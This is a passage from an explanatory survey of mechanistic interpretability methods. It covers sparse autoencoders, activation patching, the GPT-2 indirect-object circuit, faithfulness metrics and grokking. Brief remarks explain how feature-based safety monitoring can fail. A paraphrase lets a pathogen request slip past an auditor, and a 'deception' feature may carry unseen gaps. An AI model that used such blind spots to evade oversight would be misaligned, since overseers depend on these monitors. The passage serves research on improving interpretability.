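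Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on about one input in a thousand, and half of the possible pairs are harmless neighbours. If each is active on 30% of inputs, two or more are active on 47%. Real networks also have many more dimensions than a plane. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

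The first neuron, which measures the horizontal position, takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features. Anyone studying it alone would find that three unrelated features raise its value and two lower it. The useful parts here are the five directions, which can't be found by studying any single neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find them without knowing in advance what they are or how many exist. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from the first network's activations. It takes an activation vector h, computes a much longer vector z of feature strengths, and rebuilds h from z:

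z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Without this second penalty the autoencoder could copy h, because z has more entries than h. Researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. They also have to fix the length of the columns of W_dec, because otherwise training would lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

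The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For a lone feature of true strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Some newer versions avoid this by changing φ. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths, and JumpReLU zeroes those below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested dictionaries of both kinds alongside older ones that use a ReLU. After training, a language model usually labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

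An autoencoder describes the state of a layer, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from its input and so describes a step of the computation.

TC(x) = W_dec φ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

The loss has the same form, with ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² as its first term. Transcoders are more useful for finding mechanisms because the direct connection from a feature in one transcoder to a feature in a later one is the same for every prompt, whereas connections through a real MLP depend on which of its neurons are active. The strength of the direct connection is the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input weights. Some transcoders write to several later layers, and a later section uses them to trace a language model's answer.

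### What the dictionaries contained

In 2023 Anthropic trained autoencoders on a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder it studied most closely learned 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how well a single hypothesis explained each one's activity. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

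In 2024 the company did the same for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages. When the team fixed that feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. This is better evidence for the feature's label than the rater's scores, because the team changed the feature directly and the output changed to match the label.

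Autoencoders also worked on image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family Olah's team had described. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Results like these made superposition more plausible, but the size of a dictionary is not evidence for it, because an autoencoder with 34 million slots can return far more features than the layer has neurons, whether or not the model uses them.

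### Split, absorbed and missing features

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that choice partly determines what the features mean. As a dictionary grows, a feature often splits into several. In Anthropic's small model, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. These distinctions are all real, but the method does not establish which level of detail the model uses.

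Absorption is worse because it makes a good label wrong. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions. On "short", both should be active at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to build the first letter into the "short" feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in autoencoders for several language models. Someone monitoring a feature labelled "deception" would have no warning of gaps like these.

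Autoencoders also learn different features when researchers retrain them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data and the same target model, changing only the random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than the newer TopK kind. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written in September 2026, describes the same problem across research teams, which produced conflicting maps of a single model. It adds that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

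If the features were the network's own parts, two runs of the same method should mostly find the same ones. Since only 30% matched, "the model has a feature for X" is often a statement about one dictionary. The unmatched features may still be real, because each run may find a different sample of a larger set. Autoencoders can also find readable features in networks with random weights, which a later section discusses.

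Dictionaries of learned features also miss some of the information in a model's activations. In 2024, OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When it put activations rebuilt from those features back into the model, the predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Nearly two thirds of that dictionary's features never activated on a large sample of text. A circuit built from such features can leave out a step because the dictionary has no feature for it.

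### The same sentence in other words

Ladner and Althoff looked at a different kind of instability. In their example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen match that sense of "culture". After a slight paraphrase, the most active features concern workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

They tested five small open models with three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym from a standard database, replacing all the content words before a given word, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. An index of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 survive, and at 0.13 fewer than five do. These are averages over layers for three of the models:

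| Model and method | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The losses of 73% and 95% that the paper highlights come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the least stable case. The others lose less when a single word is replaced with a synonym, and neither autoencoders nor transcoders are consistently more stable.

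An attack finds one bad paraphrase but can't rule out worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which proves a limit for a whole region of inputs. For each sentence, they built a continuous set of activations that encloses the ones its paraphrases produce. They then proved an upper bound on the largest error δ that the autoencoder or transcoder makes in any entry, across all activations in that set. Attacks give a lower bound on the same error. For GPT-2, both bounds rise in the later layers, to a level that they think arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The proofs cover one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

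They also retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the loss. The certified error fell by about 90%, and the autoencoder used fewer features per input. Even so, they could guarantee survival under a paraphrase for only two or three of the top 20 features.

However, GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases. If a synonym changes what the model computes, a faithful set of features should change too, so Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to the model. A synonym database can also suggest a word with the wrong sense. A more precise test would use only paraphrases that barely change the model's output probabilities and count the features that still change.

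### Cammarata's case for neurons

By 2026, researchers had given up neurons for learned features, which had serious faults of their own. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that giving up neurons was a mistake. Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper on circuits and now works at the startup Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He began with the old neuron for cats and cars. He looked again for one thing that the images activating it might share, and saw a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. These cases matter more than the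 original insight because they could have shown that the description was wrong.

Cammarata also rejects the circuit in which a car feature seemed to be represented across dog neurons. Superposition requires a later part of the network to recover the car feature from that combination of neurons, and he says none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right form.

He had once found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which he now blames on the architecture. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then varied the size by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that neurons in a smaller network will combine unrelated things, but in his smaller networks they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This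 is a good test of the two ideas, though image classifiers may need far fewer features than language models do.

He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Thezvi's review of the essay quotes another example, a neuron that fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali were also "pr" words.

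Explanations like this can be too easy to find. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that all of them are manufactured in Italy. He means this sympathetically, but it also shows how easily a clever reader can find a common property for almost any list. A description found this way needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it, ideally chosen by someone else. The V shape has been tested this way informally.

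### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted numbers come from preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports explanations for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had explained 1.7% of the same model's 307,200 neurons.

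Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the jump. The two figures measure different things. In 2023 a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a second step used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The 1.7% is the share of neurons, 5,203 in all, whose explanations accounted for at least about half of the variance in their activations. The 2026 audits tested whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can have one even if a short description predicts its exact activations badly. The Qwen figure also comes from a different model and counts poles rather than neurons, so a neuron with one meaning at each pole counts as clean twice.

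Even before the essay, such percentages varied widely with the method. *Anthropic's SoLU*, a summary of work from 2022, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers. So thezvi is right that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Better tools surely account for part of the change, but nobody can say how much until someone applies both measures to the same neurons.

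Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on which weak activations one includes. This matters in the five-feature example, where the first neuron's positive activations are 1.00 for feature 1 but only 0.31 for features 2 and 5. Anyone who ignored activations below 0.5 would conclude that the neuron's positive side detects only feature 1, even though the network is in superposition by construction.

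### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world.

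The joke's serious point is that a neuron's label describes when it fires, but an explanation of a mechanism must also cover what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Cammarata partly agrees, since he now prefers to describe neurons as control flow, by what they let through and what they keep out. But this kind of description is harder to audit than a list of images that activate a neuron.

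*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label nearly every neuron and still not know what a model computes by combining them. Potts's "hunch" seems too harsh for the retrained image networks, which are a real experiment, but fairer for the language models, where the published evidence is still an audit with flexible criteria.

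Superposition would remain even if every neuron had a single clear function. All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL write into a residual stream with 1,600 entries, so their output directions must overlap heavily. Cammarata could be right about the neurons, and researchers would still need a method for reading the stream.

According to the essay, a companion paper will give more detail on the language models, including some with trillions of parameters. IBTimes UK describes that paper as still to come. A blind test would be the most useful thing it could include. People or programs would use the proposed descriptions to predict both strong and weak activations on new text.

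### Training a network to have readable parts

Researchers can also change how the network is trained, to give it clearer parts from the start. Anthropic tried a mild version of this in 2022 with SoLU, a replacement for the usual function inside each neuron. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the share of neurons with a quick, clear interpretation rose from 35% to 60% with no loss of performance. But the change may have made some features that were already hard to interpret harder to find.

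Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many patterns. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for each of a set of simple tasks on Python code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models at the same level of performance.

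One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy that mark's type to the end of the string. These parts belong to the model itself, so the explanation doesn't rely on a replacement model that could behave differently.

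Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse model's circuit explains a dense model only if someone shows that the dense one works the same way. The team proposed "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, but had only preliminary results for them.

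### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition works on an existing network and splits its weights instead of its activations. Take a small matrix that is the sum of two simpler ones:

[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5 · [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 · [1 −1; −1 1]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) On the input (1, 1) the second component contributes nothing, and on (1, −1) the first contributes nothing. The matrix therefore has two parts with separate functions, but each of its four weights belongs to both, so looking at the weights one at a time would never reveal the parts.

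For a real network, training searches for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2025. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a successor that randomly reduces the components that seem unneeded, to check that the output stays the same without them at full strength.

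The components must add up to the original weights, so the method doesn't leave an unexplained remainder the way an autoencoder does. The components are also parts of the network's computation, which brings them closer to what "mechanism" is supposed to mean. But finding them takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues called the first method impractical for this reason and because it was sensitive to settings, and their own improved version handled only slightly larger models. Researchers still have to work out what each component does, and their choices about simplicity affect where one component ends and the next begins.

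## Finding the parts that cause the behaviour

Once researchers have chosen the parts, they need to find out which ones produce the target behaviour. They can start by training a probe to see where the activations contain relevant information. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information that can be read out of a network. But a probe can succeed even when the network never uses the information, as in the earlier example of the carry.

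Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe to read a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's last layer, and then deleted what the probe had relied on. If the probe reads a single direction, given by a vector w of length 1, the deletion turns an activation vector h into

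h − (w · h)w

The researchers trained a new probe on the remaining activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
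|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Syntactic role (41 classes) | 76% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet deleting that information did not harm BERT's performance. Deleting part of speech clearly did. Deleting syntactic role removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and random deletions did nearly as much damage, so this result can't be interpreted without that control. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage a deletion did.

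In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the control did, so BERT may use that information a little. Earlier layers may already have used it. A probe's accuracy therefore supports only the claim that the information is decodable, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*.

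### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Setting the part's activation to zero is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share. For example, if a head always signals that a name comes next and also signals which name, mean ablation keeps the first signal and removes the second.

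Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a network with that part's activation from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one part's activation from that run and inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

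Most patches have a partial effect, so researchers report how much of the behaviour each one recovers. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupted one. Patching one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.5, which recovers 75% of the gap.

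recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%

For these two prompts, the head's clean activation is enough to close three quarters of the gap, but that figure doesn't measure the head's share of the computation. If two heads carry the same signal and either is sufficient, patching one restores the behaviour fully, whereas if both are necessary, patching one restores nothing. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, distinguishes these cases, because losing one of two redundant heads does no damage while losing one of two necessary heads destroys the behaviour.

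The number doesn't show what the head does either. Patching the residual stream at the one changed word, before the first layer, restores 100%, but only because it amounts to changing the word back. The percentage also depends on the measure. If the same three results are converted into the probability of "Mary" as against "John", they become 98%, 12% and 92%, and the recovery is 93%.

Patching one head can change everything downstream of it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to isolate the effect along a particular route. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they ran the original prompt but replaced that head's output with its output on another prompt, and held every other attention head at its original output. The change could then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. To study the head's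 effect on a later head, they let the change reach only the later head's query, key or value, and recomputed the rest as normal.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, if one counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Testing them one by one on many prompts takes a long time, and larger models have far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the measure m:

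effect ≈ (a_new − a_old) · ∂m/∂a

A gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect treats the network as linear around the original activation, so it can be badly wrong. Let m = max(0, a − 1), and let the patch change a from 0 to 3. The true effect on m is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the original and patched values. At a = 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

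### How GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John

Wang and colleagues used these interventions to study how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. For ablation and patching, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

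They worked backwards from the logits, first using path patching to find three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the score of "Mary". From the last word, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. They also copy names in general, since passing a name through their weights put that name among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect where the copying heads attend by changing their queries. Patching those four made the copying heads attend more to "John". Tracing back another step, the team found the heads that detect the repeated name.

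The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, listed here roughly in the order in which they act:

| Group | Main attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
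| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name mover heads | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | Varies | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses attention to it, and copies the name that remains. The signal between the heads mostly encodes the repeated name's position. Patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads to indicate the wrong position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

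The negative name movers would have been hard to predict from the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The induction heads are also surprising because they supply a position here, rather than copying the next token as they do in "ABABA". A head's name describes what it does on one task, but heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

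The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

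### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C under this ablation, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M. They defined three criteria.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
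- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖ means "without".
- Minimality requires every head v to matter in at least some condition. There must be a set K such that removing v as well changes the result, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, either of which can do the task. An explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because ablating that subcircuit leaves nothing in the explanation, while the model can still do the task. An explanation that includes both is minimal even though removing either one alone changes nothing, because each is necessary once the other is removed.

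The circuit looked complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst set, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole logit difference. On minimality, every head made a difference of at least 1% of that total, which is a low bar. The team also tested a smaller circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers, among others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing random sets or groups readily showed that it was incomplete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would mean picking the worse explanation.

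The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the team never ablated in these tests. Removing any single MLP after the first still leaves the model able to do the task well, but removing all of them makes it fail. The 87% is therefore a score for the choice of attention heads, with the MLPs working as usual.

### Heads that take over

The team discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse, because other heads had started copying the name. Researchers call this self-repair. Because it can happen, an ablation with little effect is poor evidence that a part does nothing.

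Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero and so favours networks that tolerate failures. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Path patching is a good safeguard because it measures a head's direct contribution while holding the heads that might compensate at their usual outputs. Researchers should also ablate similar heads together, then repeat the search in the damaged model to see which heads have become important. These steps can still miss some backup heads, as the gap of 3.09 shows.

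### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had defined this circuit as connections between heads at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at those words, which matches the hypothesis better, gave a median score well over 100%. Ablating at every word lowered the scores, as did using activations from another prompt instead of averages.

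The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging over prompts comes before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%) / 2 = 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100% can result from large errors that cancel.

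Some of this variation arises because two valid ablation methods can define different target behaviours. Zero ablation destroys the signal that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to include whatever produces that signal. Mean ablation over prompts that all end in a name preserves the signal, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues recommend deciding which task the circuit should explain, ablating connections if the circuit consists of connections, and describing the procedure exactly. They also encourage evaluating the worst case as well as the average, which would expose errors that cancel out in the average.

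### Waking a dormant pathway

If features are directions, researchers will want to patch a direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let v be a vector of length 1. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along v gives

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is not connected to the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but changing it would change the output. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

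Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, but the difference along v came from the disconnected unit, and the patch spread it to the dormant one. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference in favour of the right name. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased that difference, which is odd if the MLP contains the signal. The MLP's 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream with 768 entries, so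 at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations can't affect anything later. When the team deleted the part of the direction in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the average preference, and still removed 127.5% after the deletion. So a researcher who patches a direction should also patch the whole component, repeat the original patch with the disconnected part deleted, and check that the patched activations stay within their normal range. The same illusion may explain why methods for editing facts in a model can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

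Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since intuitively good explanations could also meet it. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, as Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small network one can choose new coordinates in which the suspicious direction is the one that carries the signal. They answer that in GPT-2 such a change would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts. This answer seems adequate if an explanation gives the MLP a role, because it must then account for why patching the entire MLP doesn't work.

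### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, a program that works backwards from the output, ablates one connection at a time, and discards it if the output hardly changes. Other programs train a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the output, or keep the connections with the highest attribution scores.

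*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods. Each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark scores each circuit with a version of the recovery formula, in which 0 means no better than a model with everything ablated and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. A method's distance from the full model is the area between 1 and the curve of its scores plotted against circuit size, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from an open competition. The table gives some of the distances on names (the indirect-object task) and on multiple-choice questions.

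| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods (competition) | 0.03 | 0.02 | not run |
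| Unstable connections filtered out (competition) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

No method is best everywhere. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average in the original benchmark. Exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The competition's filtering method, which discards connections that help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, improved several results but did much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama.

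The distances are not very informative about small circuits. The area weights each range of circuit sizes by its width, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections contribute only about 1% of the result. A circuit that a person could read would be in that range.

The benchmark's other score, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The average of four methods scored 2.43 on GPT-2 small, so its circuits favoured the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits probably leave out parts like the negative name movers. They may be useful for finding the parts that help the model do the task, but they don't explain its actual confidence.

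Language models can now do interpretability research, but the indirect-object circuit has become a poor test of this ability because a model may remember the circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and identifies some of the heads by number, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

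MIB also tests whether methods can find a particular variable. For two-digit addition, as in the earlier 42+35 example, it patches the carry from one sum into another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. With distributed alignment search at its best layer, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of these tests, compared with 58% when selecting ordinary neurons and 55% when selecting sparse autoencoder features. Either the methods missed part of the carry, or Llama does not add by the method taught in school.

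## A worked case: networks that learned modular arithmetic

Researchers only partly understand how language models add, but they know a great deal about how a small network trained only to add does it. The addition is modular, which means that the sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, like hours on a clock. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer adds modulo 113. Its account is probably the closest the field has to a finished explanation, though later work has qualified it.

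### The delayed jump

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes three tokens, "a b =", and predicts the answer c at the last one. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss.

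The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, so by then it must have had some general procedure, not just a memorised table. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### Adding with waves

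The recovered procedure treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding (the learned table of token vectors) turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa) and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two pairs by the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

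The output weights apply one more identity for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This last step is easy for a network, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input and can be fixed weights. The step before it is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input. Finally the network adds up the results for several frequencies:

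score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

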